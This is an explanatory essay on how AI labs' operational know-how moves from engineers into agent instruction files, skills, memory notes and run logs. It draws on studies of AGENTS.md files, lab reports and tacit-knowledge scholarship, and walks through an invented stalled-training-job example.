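# When an AI lab's working knowledge moves from its engineers into agent instructions, memories and logs

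## What is an engineer's know-how, and where can an agent keep it?

AI labs train their models on clusters of many thousands of machines. Engineers start the training jobs, work out why a job has stopped, replace failed parts and change the software that connects the machines. A growing share of this work now goes to agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands, reading files and changing systems. An engineer who has looked after a cluster for years has much of the necessary knowledge in her head. An agent lacks that experience, so the lab writes down what it needs to know, and the agent adds its own notes. The lab may end up with a fuller record of this knowledge than it had before, or with systems that nobody on its staff can explain, check or restore.

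Know-how is the working knowledge people need to run, repair and change a system. Some of it is easy to state, such as the command that restarts a job. Some of it is tacit, which means that people use it but haven't put it into words, or can't. For example, an engineer may see trouble in the graph of a training run before she can say what about the curve worries her.

The standard account of how organisations retain knowledge is a 1991 article by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson in the *Academy of Management Review*. *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, a study of its influence, counted more than 300 articles that cite it. Quotewise's *James P. Walsh* reproduces Walsh and Ungson's definition of organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's history that people can use in present decisions. The summary in Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge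 Repositories* divides this memory among five stores, and each has a counterpart in an AI lab. Individuals remember past failures. Culture is the shared way staff see and talk about problems, such as a common habit of ignoring a certain alarm. Transformations are the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, such as the steps for launching a training job. Structure assigns roles, such as who is on call at night. Ecology is the physical workplace, which affects who overhears whom.

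The list gives no separate place to an organisation's own files and databases, where an agent's knowledge has to be kept. People have tended to turn to files second. *Technology Is Not Enough*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that people are about five times more likely to ask a friend or colleague than to consult another source of information. That figure predates AI agents, but it suggests that a workplace can function with much of its knowledge unwritten, and an agent cannot pick up what staff say to each other in a corridor.

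### Why an agent starts each session without memory

Training fixes the numbers inside a model, and ordinary use does not change them. An agent holds what it finds out about a cluster during a task only in its context window, the text that the model can take in at one time. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, explains in the documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, that each new session, or continuous stretch of work, starts with an empty window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

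UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of teaching slides, gives an example of an agent repeating a mistake in a new session. On Monday a user and an agent spend forty minutes working on a command that prints file paths in a form that Python on Windows cannot use. They make one wrong repair and one reversal along the way. On Wednesday the user asks a new session for a related change in the same project, and the agent writes the same faulty command.

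A larger window only postpones the problem. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* points out that even a window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) fills up, and that performance declines well before the limit. Knowledge can also be lost during a session. When the conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) warns that the summary may omit a detail the work still needs. Claude Code then reloads the project's main instruction file from disk, but it has no such copy of a remark that the user only typed into the chat.

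### Four written stores

Instruction files are the most public of the four. An instruction file is a plain text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that holds a project's commands, conventions and warnings. Engineers write it, sometimes from a draft the agent generates by reading the code. Claude Code loads the main file at the start of every session. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reads its own before doing any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. The file is normally kept with the code in version control, the system that records every change and who made it. Colleagues and agents with a copy of the project therefore get the same text, and earlier versions remain available.

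Instruction files are short. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of them from open-source projects and found a median of 485 words for Claude Code and 335.5 for Codex. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines, because agents follow longer files less reliably. An instruction is seldom deleted by accident, but it can lose its effect in other ways. Claude Code treats the text as context and does not enforce it, and when two instructions conflict, the agent may follow either. Files in subfolders load only when the agent opens something there, and if one exceeds a size limit, the agent receives the beginning and a note to read the rest. Someone editing the file may cut an instruction to save space, or leave in a stale one that was right when written but no longer matches the system.

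A skill is a folder containing a file of steps, often with scripts and reference documents, so it can hold a whole procedure where an instruction file holds a line. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. People write most of the content by hand, though Anthropic also suggests asking the agent to record what worked and what went wrong at the end of a task. To save room in the context window, the agent reads only each skill's name and description at startup and opens the full text when a task seems to match, according to Agent Skills, the project that publishes the format. Anyone with the folder can read the skill, and it works across products from different makers. The description is the weak point, because if an engineer describes the fix for a stalled job only as "network maintenance",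 an agent facing a stalled job may never open it.

Agent memories are notes that the agent writes for later sessions. Claude Code keeps an index file for each project and loads its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes at the start of a session. The agent opens the more detailed notes when it needs them. The notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent does not have them. Codex extracts notes in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while. OpenAI's *Memories* describes the feature as off by default and advises teams to keep any guidance that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other shared documents.

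An agent writing such a note must, as Anthropic puts it, decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The maker's rules shape that choice, and they can change. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* listed debugging insights and architecture notes among the things Claude saves. In a later version, Anthropic says that Claude skips whatever it can derive from the code, such as architecture and debugging fixes. That makes sense for a bug whose fix is in the code, but a faulty machine leaves no trace there, and the agent may or may not decide to record it.

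Agents on different machines can share memory. *Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's hosted service, lets several agents use the same memory stores, and *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, a write-up of an Anthropic talk, describes an agent with read-only access to a store for a whole organisation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process, called "dreaming", that reviews past sessions and reorganises the notes. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, argue that giving each agent its own memory creates silos, where people update some copies of a rule and miss others. Notes disappear when someone deletes them or replaces the machine that held the only copy, and merging notes to tidy them can remove a detail without anyone noticing.

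Run logs hold the most information but are kept for the shortest time. Claude Code automatically writes a transcript of each session to the user's machine, including the file contents and command output that pass through the agent's tools. A new session does not load these transcripts, so a person or an agent has to look for them. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days but keeps the agent's memory notes. The programmer Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of transcripts, called the deletion a nasty default and published a setting that postpones it by 274 years. In *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*, Tsukuboshi (2026) describes learning of the deletion only after searching for conversations more than a month old and finding none. The transcripts are unencrypted and include any password that a command prints, so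 Anthropic suggests a shorter retention period to users who want to reduce that exposure. These are defaults for individual users, and a lab can keep its logs for longer or copy them to a central archive.

### An invented example: the stalled training job

In an invented example, a training job running on 400 machines stops making progress during the night. Each machine processes its share of the data and then waits for results from the others, so one machine that stops responding holds up the whole job. After ten minutes the software times out and prints an error naming a healthy machine that was only waiting for results.

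The engineer on duty has seen two stalls like this before. Both came just after technicians had worked on a rack, and both times the cause was a network card that passed its test when idle but lost data under load. She also knows that the machine named in the error message is seldom the faulty one. One of the technicians mentioned over lunch that they were at rack 14 yesterday, so she is fairly sure where to look.

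The engineer types "test the network links in rack 14 under load". The agent runs the idle test first, which every machine passes, then the loaded test, which machine 14-07 fails. It removes that machine and restarts the job from the last saved point. The log now records every command with its time and output, more exactly than the engineer will remember them in a month. It doesn't include the two earlier stalls, the lunch or how sure she was, because she typed none of that, so a later reader can't tell why she chose rack 14.

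At the end of the session the agent saves a note: "Job stall traced to network card in 14-07. Error named a different machine. Idle test passes, load test fails. Removed machine and restarted." The note keeps the most useful part of the diagnosis. But it leaves out the measurements and the fact that the agent tested only one rack, so a reader cannot tell whether other cards were also failing. The note is also stored on one engineer's machine.

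A week later someone restarts a job with 14-07 included, the job stalls, and the team adds a line to the shared instruction file: "Never include 14-07 in training jobs." Every agent on the project receives the warning, but the line omits the stall, the test and the card. After a technician replaces the card, agents following the line will still leave a working machine idle, and a reader won't know from the line what to check before deleting it. The log could help settle the question, but the default setting deletes it after 30 days.

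Better writing would preserve part of this. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* recommends keeping the reason beside any consequential rule, so that a later contributor can evaluate that reason when requirements change. Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose a format in which each rule includes the conditions under which it applies, the action, the purpose and a link to its source. UT Austin splits the material between two files. AGENTS.md contains a short warning about Windows paths, and a dated entry in a separate history file explains why the obvious repair fails. Agents search the history file only when they need it. This keeps the loaded file short and still protects the fix from someone who wants to remove it as unnecessary.

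Automatic summarising tends to work against such care. Many memory systems break each document into separate facts as they store it. Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mem++* that a memo changing a decision is then stored only as a link between a thing and a value, without its reason, conditions or approval. They keep every document whole instead. That would have preserved the transcript of the stalled job, but not what the engineer knew and never typed.

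### Understanding, auditing and rebuilding

The lab needs to be able to understand, audit and rebuild its systems, and losing the log would harm these abilities differently from losing the engineer. Understanding a system means having a mental model of how it is built and why it behaves as it does, good enough to predict the effect of a change or diagnose a fault nobody has seen before. Auditing means establishing from evidence what people and agents did to the system, when, and on whose authority. Rebuilding means getting a working system back after a loss, from whatever code, settings, procedures and people remain.

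If the engineer stays but the log expires, the lab can still diagnose the next stall, but it cannot prove to an outsider what the agent changed that night. If she leaves and the lab archives the log, an auditor can replay every command, but the staff will be puzzled by the next error message that points to the wrong machine. With a thorough set of skills, an agent might bring the cluster back after a power failure even though nobody present could say why one machine is missing from the list. Staff who understand the cluster well may still be unable to restore it if the only copy of its settings is lost.

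In a test by Yehia and colleagues, a model did much better at one of these abilities than at another. They tested memory systems on 443 documents from a fictional organisation, covering eighteen months in which later decisions revise earlier ones. When their own system supplied the documents, gpt-4.1-mini scored 83.0 out of 100 on "audit replay" questions and 21.5 on "justification chains". None of the other systems they compared scored above 22.7 on justification chains. The test had only 73 questions. The model is also a small one from 2025, and a stronger one might recover more of the reasons from the same documents.

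## How much of the AI labs' working knowledge has already moved?

Anthropic says agents write most of the code it adds to its systems, and OpenAI says almost all of its staff use Codex. A few of the companies' accounts also describe engineers writing down what they know so that agents can act on it. Both companies sell the agents they are reporting on, and most of the numbers are their own.

### A product with no hand-written code

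In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started a software product in an empty repository (the version-controlled folder that holds a project's files) and decided to write none of its code themselves. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the result after five months. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and roughly 1,500 changes had gone into the repository. The team had grown to seven engineers, and hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product. The team estimates that it built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have needed to write the code by hand.

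The engineers spent much of their time working out what information Codex needed and supplying it. They described each task in a prompt and let the agent carry it out. If it failed, they asked what was missing, which might be a tool, a rule or an explanation, and had Codex add that to the repository. Lopopolo's guiding principle is that if an agent can't access something in its context while it runs, that thing effectively doesn't exist for it. This excluded Google Docs, chat threads and the engineers' own memories. If the team made a design decision on Slack, the workplace chat service, it would be as unavailable to Codex as it would be unknown to an employee who joined three months later, so somebody had to write it into a file.

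Some of these files hold reasons as well as instructions. For complex work, the repository contains a plan with a running log of progress and decisions. The engineer in the invented stall could have recorded her reason for suspecting rack 14 in such a log. The team keeps these documents in a folder that it treats as its system of record. It had earlier tried using a single large manual, which failed.

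Other know-how went into programs. The team uses linters, which automatically check code for rule violations. A senior engineer might once have made the same correction repeatedly in reviews, but now the linter's error message includes instructions for the agent to fix the fault. One rule requires code to check the form of incoming data, or use tools that guarantee it, so that the agent does not build on a guess. When a check fails, the agent receives an error about a rule it could have overlooked in a long document. However, the check may not record why the rule exists.

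So engineers can put enough in writing for agents to build a working product and keep it running for several months. But this was a favourable case. The repository started empty, so nobody had years of unwritten experience with the system to pass on, as the staff of an old training cluster would. The people who made the decisions were still there to help when Codex got stuck, and nobody tested how useful the files would be without their help. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment, and says the team does not yet know how coherent the design will remain over the years.

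The team sometimes had Codex rewrite part of a public library, a package of ready-made code, so that the agent could inspect and change all of the replacement code. This may also have reduced the help available from outside, because only OpenAI's staff and agents can know the replacement, whereas a popular library is known to many other programmers.

### What analysts know about the data

A second OpenAI project deals with an older and messier body of knowledge. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an internal tool that answers employees' questions about company data, such as how many people used a product last month. More than 3,500 employees use the data platform, which holds 70,000 datasets. Many of the tables look alike, and one employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how they differ, such as whether they include logged-out users.

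The agent draws on six layers of context:

1. Table usage covers the names and types of the columns, how one table derives from another, and past queries, from which the agent can tell which tables analysts usually combine.
2. Human annotations are descriptions by specialists, including known problems that a reader could not easily infer from the data.
3. Codex enrichment comes from the code that produces each table. Codex reads it to find out, for example, whether a table covers only traffic from ChatGPT itself.
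4. Institutional knowledge comes from Slack, Google Docs and Notion, where staff have written about launches, outages, codenames and the official definitions of measures.
5. Memory holds corrections and discoveries from earlier conversations.
6. Runtime context is what the agent learns by querying the data directly when its stored information is missing or stale.

Specialists wrote the annotations for others to use, but much of the other material is a by-product of ordinary work, such as a query an analyst wrote to get an answer or a message someone posted because a service had gone down. The agent can use this material without anyone having to explain what they know. When an employee asked why use of ChatGPT's connections to other services had dipped in December, the agent traced the dip to a fault in data logging that began on 13 November 2025.

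Lopopolo's principle has a limit. Codex could not read Slack threads from his repository, but Xu and colleagues gave their agent a way to search Slack. So what an agent can know depends partly on which of the lab's existing records it is allowed to open. Neither agent can read what people never typed.

The memory layer records some of that when a user corrects a mistake. The agent offers to save the correction for that user or for everyone, and users can edit the saved notes. In one case, the agent had to select an experiment's data by matching an exact piece of text from the experiment's settings. Without a saved note, it had tried to match similar text. An analyst who had run the experiment could easily have known the right text without thinking to put it in a guide.

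Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two screenshots of an agent asked how many logged-in people used ChatGPT's image generator each day over the past 30 days. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes 41 seconds; with memory, it took 1 minute 22 seconds because it could find the right tables. However, this is a single question that the tool's builders picked, and the screenshots show how long the agent took, but not whether its answer was right.

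OpenAI checks the agent's answers by running it on a fixed set of questions and comparing its results with those of queries that people wrote by hand. The lab therefore still relies on staff who know the data well enough to write a correct query. If staff lost that ability, the lab would have trouble adding reliable questions when the data changed.

### Who uses agents, and who uses skills

Neither project shows how common such work is across a lab. The broadest figures come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the use of Codex up to 11 June 2026 among individuals with personal accounts, organisational users with business or enterprise accounts, and OpenAI's own workforce.

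| Measure | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex, among people active on Codex or ChatGPT | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of the output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT together | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Used at least one skill in a week, among active Codex users | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Never had two agents working at once during a week, among Codex users | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

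The 99.8% is Codex's share of the text that Codex and ChatGPT generate for OpenAI's workers, so it leaves out everything those workers write, decide or say without either product. It means that they have switched from a chatbot to an agent. An employee who used Codex for an hour a week and never opened ChatGPT would have a share of 100%.

Skills are closer to know-how, because a skill contains a procedure. The share of all active Codex users who used a skill at least once in a week rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. That count includes skills that come with Codex or that OpenAI distributes separately, such as those for generating images and handling PDF files, which contain nothing about the user's own workplace. Custom skills can contain a team's guidelines for its charts or a research workflow, to take two examples from Johnston and colleagues. They found that custom skills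 were most widely used at OpenAI, so its staff have turned at least some of their own procedures into skills. The figures count someone who uses one skill once in a week the same as someone who uses one for every task, and they do not measure how many of a team's procedures remain unwritten.

Johnston and colleagues used an automated classifier to sort requests by type, and engineering operations (infrastructure work) was among the largest categories. OpenAI's workers did more of it with Codex than organisational users did, and it made up a relatively large share of the output among staff who don't manage others.

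The heaviest users also leave agents running for longer than anyone could watch. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, an employee's agents worked a combined 71 hours in an average day, which is possible only if several run at once. When one of those agents discovers that a setting causes a fault, the discovery appears first in the run log, and people may never learn of it. This kind of know-how starts in the logs rather than moving there from engineers.

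Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI is an unusual workplace. It doesn't limit how much AI its staff use, and they often teach each other about it informally. In legal, recruiting and similar departments, Codex's share of AI output rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month in the spring of 2026, during a company campaign that included training sessions. People were passing on a new kind of knowledge, how to get good work out of agents, partly face to face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* points out that all the study's numbers come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

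### Code and research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of production code that the company merged in May. Before the release of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracing method misses some of Claude's lines and because programs automatically generate some of the remaining code. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

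Claude's share of the code doesn't measure how well engineers understand it. An engineer who works out a design in detail and has Claude type it adds the same lines to that share as one who asks for a result and accepts whatever comes back, but only the first is sure to know how the code works. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing the work. One employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

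Some projects involve so much detail that probably no one person knows it all. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that made a class of errors one thousand times less common in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic explains that people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads. The engineer could know the project's purpose and result without being able to explain a particular fix.

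Anthropic published a second set of figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures use a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it without a person. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

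By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

The share of work that Claude leads is more informative about know-how than the share of code, because when someone supplies only a high-level prompt, Claude has to work out the method, and the supervisor may never learn it in detail. But the measurement has weaknesses. Anthropic warns that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Mint reports that the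 index also relies on Slack messages and other work records. Like run logs, these omit what an engineer thought but never typed, so the method could undercount the human part of the work where the knowledge is tacit.

### Two infrastructure faults

Individual cases show more clearly what agents know during a repair. Anthropic's *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, an older collection of interviews with staff who use the agent heavily, describes a failure in clusters that run Kubernetes, widely used software that decides which machine runs which program. Kubernetes starts programs in units called pods, each of which needs a network address. The clusters went down and would not start new pods.

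The company's business data team gave Claude Code screenshots of its monitoring dashboards. The agent could not see the controls of Google Cloud, which hosted the clusters, so it told the staff which menus to open, one after another, until they found a warning that the clusters had run out of addresses for pods. Claude Code then supplied the exact commands to create a new pool of addresses and attach it to the cluster.

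Normally the team would have called in colleagues who specialise in systems or networking, but this time it didn't need to. A model can learn a good deal about Kubernetes and Google Cloud in training, because both have extensive public documentation, so the know-how probably didn't come from a file the specialists had written. So a lab can depend less on its own experts without having recorded anything they know. The specialists still have their knowledge, but they get one fewer chance to use it, and they may not hear that the clusters ran out of addresses. The data team saw each step, but being able to follow directions through a menu doesn't mean it would know where to look on its own.

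*When AI builds itself* describes the more recent case, which comes from model training. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs and tested environment settings one at a time. These settings tell a program how to behave on a particular machine. Claude traced the crash to a single obscure debugging option, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days.

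Claude could not have identified the option from general knowledge of public software alone. It found the option by experiment, as a patient engineer would have, and the run log then contained a fact about Anthropic's systems that quite possibly no employee had known that morning. Anthropic does not say whether anyone saved this fact in an instruction file or a memory, or whether the engineer learned to recognise the same crash.

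The interviews do describe ways of keeping such findings. At the end of each task, the data team asks Claude Code to summarise the session and suggest improvements to the project's instruction file. Security engineers have it condense documentation from several sources into troubleshooting guides, which they give it as context when something breaks. The data team also tells new data scientists to ask Claude Code how the code fits together. The agent reads the instruction files to answer, taking over part of the job of an experienced colleague.

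Anthropic chose these two cases, and the agent succeeded both times. They show that agents can do this work at a lab and that some teams write down the results. We can't tell from them how often that happens, but debugging was already among the most common uses of Claude when Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers in 2025.

### Who did the work, and who knows how

The figures above all count code, text, users or tasks, and none of them measures where the know-how is. A lab can fill its repositories with instructions while its engineers still know as much as before. The engineer in the invented stall would still distrust the machine named in the error message after a month of letting an agent type her commands. She might not after three years, but a count of the commands wouldn't show whether she did.

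One Anthropic test came closer to measuring know-how, because it concerned choosing what to try next. Its researchers took 129 moments from real sessions in which staff investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the person's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

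The person was known to have gone wrong at these moments. At a further 127 moments where the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Staff evidently still had judgement that the models could not match from the text of the session. However, the judge was also a Claude model, and the test does not show whether the staff's advantage came from knowing facts about Anthropic's systems or from a good general sense of how to investigate.

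The other evidence about what staff retain is anecdotal. *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who says that on some days "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Another recalls that people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and sees each request that now goes to Claude as a lost chance to work together. Those favours were also one way engineers passed on unwritten knowledge, and a lab may not notice losing them because the scripts still run.

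Outside checks have not settled how much has moved. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR's researchers extensive access but had the right to remove non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot weigh the removed evidence for themselves, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The assessment was also about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not where the company's know-how is.

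A lab could measure this directly by collecting faults from its own systems and giving each one to an experienced engineer without an agent, to an agent with the lab's files and memories, and to the same agent without them. The difference between the two agents' results would indicate how much the written record contributes. Faults that only the engineer solved would point to knowledge that is still unwritten or that the agent cannot use. OpenAI's pair of screenshots is a small comparison of this kind, with one question and no engineer.

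## What do engineers write down for agents, and what stays unwritten?

AI labs seldom publish the instruction files that guide agents on their training clusters. Open-source projects publish theirs along with the code, and researchers have examined thousands of them. The files contain many commands and prohibitions but few explanations. Engineers could have written many of the missing explanations in a sentence each. They may be unable to put others into words, and scholars disagree about how much know-how is like that.

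### What the files contain

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues randomly sampled 332 of the 2,303 files they had collected. Two people read each file and marked which of 16 kinds of instruction it contained. They agreed on about 80% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest.

| Category | What it covers | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Running automated tests | 75.9% |
| Implementation details | How to write the code, including style | 70.8% |
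| Architecture | Overall structure and main components | 68.1% |
| Development process | Workflow, including version control | 65.1% |
| Build and run | Compiling and starting the software | 63.0% |
| System overview | What the system is and does | 59.0% |
| Maintenance | Keeping code readable, finding and fixing bugs | 44.6% |
| Configuration and environment | Setting up the machines and settings | 38.9% |
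| Documentation and references | Further documents and links | 26.8% |
| Debugging | Handling errors and tracing faults | 25.3% |
| AI integration | The agent's role and behaviour | 24.1% |
| DevOps | Deployment, release and operations | 18.4% |
| Security | Vulnerabilities and safe practice | 14.8% |
| Performance | Speed and optimisation | 14.5% |
| User interface | Appearance and ease of use | 8.7% |
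| Project management | Planning and organisation | 5.4% |

The DevOps share follows by subtraction from the total of 2,069 labels.

Testing probably comes first because test commands already exist as text and an agent that can run the tests can check its own work. Knowledge of how to keep a training cluster running would fall mostly under debugging, DevOps and performance, each of which appears in about a quarter of the files or fewer. A lab's own files probably contain more of this knowledge, since most open-source projects have no cluster to maintain. The shares also count a file with one line about debugging the same as a file with a full guide.

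Engineers may not write down the rules they consider most important. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) summarises a study by Cai and colleagues, who collected 7,310 rules from projects that use AI programming tools and surveyed 99 practitioners. The practitioners rated constraints on a system's architecture as highly important, yet the rule files held mostly low-level instructions about workflow and formatting. Developers said they changed the rules mainly to correct an AI's mistakes, usually by adding another prohibition. Knowledge can therefore go unrecorded when no mistake prompts a rule. In the invented stall, the engineer sent the agent straight to rack 14, so the agent made no mistake and nobody had a reason to write down how she knew where to look.

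### Rules without reasons

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined a broader population of 22,854 recently active repositories on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Each had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks). Of these repositories, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level. AI models split the text of these files into 341,852 statements and classified them. In an average repository, about half of the statements were rules, and the rest were descriptions of the project or references such as commands and links.

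Zarzycki estimates that 74.0% of directives come without a reason. He uses "directive" for any statement that binds the agent to some degree, from an absolute ban to a permission. In 82.9% of the repositories, at least one directive includes a reason, but only 10.8% of repositories include an incident or other evidence, which a later engineer would need to judge whether a rule was ever justified. These estimates come from a sample of 992 repositories that one of Anthropic's models classified. Zarzycki checked 60 statements himself, but not whether they gave reasons, so the 74.0% estimate depends entirely on the model's classifications.

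*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) used a stricter definition of a reason than Zarzycki and found a far lower share of instructions that gave one. It tracked individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories, and only 0.9% of them recorded the maintainer's original reason for adding them. Zarzycki's model might count a remark that tests catch bugs as a reason, even though the remark doesn't explain what prompted the rule.

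An agent has trouble applying a rule to a new case when it doesn't know the reason for the rule. The team in the invented example wrote "Never include 14-07 in training jobs." An agent preparing an evaluation job on the same cluster can't tell whether the ban extends to it. Nor can the agent tell that machine 14-08 might fail too if it has the same model of network card. If the team had added "its network card loses data under load", an agent could work out that any job with heavy traffic between machines is at risk, and that a small job running on 14-07 alone probably isn't.

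### Why old rules are hard to delete

When a rule has no recorded reason, as with the ban on 14-07, someone who wants to delete it doesn't know what to check first, so she has to take it out and see what happens.

Chakrabarti argues that testing one instruction at a time is not enough, because two instructions may prevent the same fault. Each looks unnecessary while the other remains, but deleting both brings the fault back. A complete check has to try every combination, and *n* instructions have 2*ⁿ* combinations. The median file in his data had 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion combinations. This is a worst case, since a real maintainer can ask a colleague or search the version history, but recording the reason for an instruction when it was written would have taken one sentence.

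If people forget reasons, they should delete an instruction less readily the older it gets. Chakrabarti writes the chance of deletion at age *a*, counted in commits (saved changes to the project), as roughly

*h*(*a*) ≈ *ρ*(*a*) × *s*(*a*)

where *ρ* is the chance that someone can still recover the reason and *s* is the chance that the instruction is no longer needed. He assumes that *ρ* shrinks by the same proportion with every commit. The chances of deletion then add up to a finite total however long the project lasts, so some fraction of the instructions survives indefinitely. The file grows without limit even if the system it describes stays the same size.

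Across 247,694 instruction lifetimes, the chance of deletion fell with age. It should have risen if people had mainly removed rules because the system had changed. The fitted curve implies that the chance of recovering a reason halves every 3.1 commits and that maintainers never delete 74.5% of instructions. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as those written by others. A version of the alternative explanation, that the best instructions simply last longest, fitted the data worse. These findings are inferred from deletions, because nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered.

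When instructions do disappear, they tend to disappear together. Rewrites that cut at least three-quarters of a file accounted for 67.2% of the losses. A team making such a rewrite may remove the stale ban on 14-07 and, in the same commit, lose the warning that the error message names the wrong machine.

Chakrabarti then tested whether recording reasons would stop the growth. He took writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using exactly three sentences, and hid the requirements. A maintainer model, which saw only a vague goal and reports of failures, wrote and revised instructions for a second model. After 51 rounds, files without comments were 211.3% larger than the reference set. When the maintainer could record its reasons in comments, which the second model never saw, the files were only 1.4% larger. The second model met 44% of the hidden requirements in both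 cases. These tasks differ greatly from running a cluster, where a failure may take weeks to recur, but the test changed only the comments, so it supports his explanation in a way that the file histories cannot.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that we can pick out a face from thousands of others without being able to say how. An engineer may feel uneasy about a curve in a training graph without being able to say why, much as we recognize a face.

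A case at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, which O'Connor reports in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?*, fits Polanyi's claim. The firm wanted models to pick out the news stories and financial documents that might matter to its investment decisions. General models got this right only about half the time, and better prompts did not help. Bridgewater then used its experts and its own data to train a smaller model, which reached about 85%. The experts could evidently show the model what mattered better than they could describe it, though someone else might have written a prompt that worked. The firm could now use the experts' judgement without them, but that judgement was stored in the model's weights, where no colleague could read it.

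The sociologist Harry Collins provided the best-known evidence from laboratories. In the early 1970s he followed British scientists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser developed by a Canadian defence laboratory. Nobody built a working one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, and talking to a go-between who had never built one was not enough. Some of the details they learned this way were ones neither side had recognised as important, such as how short a particular wire in the circuit had to be. Other scholars later extended this argument to nuclear weapons.

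Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, and each has a counterpart in a lab:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't, because they are keeping it secret, haven't time or don't realise that someone else needs it. The technician's remark about rack 14 belongs here.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, as with riding a bicycle. A technician may feel when a cable has seated properly.
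- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living or working in that group. An engineer learns from her colleagues which alarms justify waking someone at three in the morning, and the answer shifts as the team and its deadlines change.

In *Hivemind*, Sundaresan (2026) proposes letting employees' AI agents exchange what they have recorded. He calls the contents of an agent's memory "residues", the traces of experience that surface while somebody works with an AI. He argues that agent memory can begin to approach only relational knowledge. This limits a lab less than it may seem, because so much cluster work consists of typing commands and reading output. The loss of collective knowledge is a bigger problem. A team can write down which alarms it ignored last month, but an agent that follows the list will not notice when the team's standards change.

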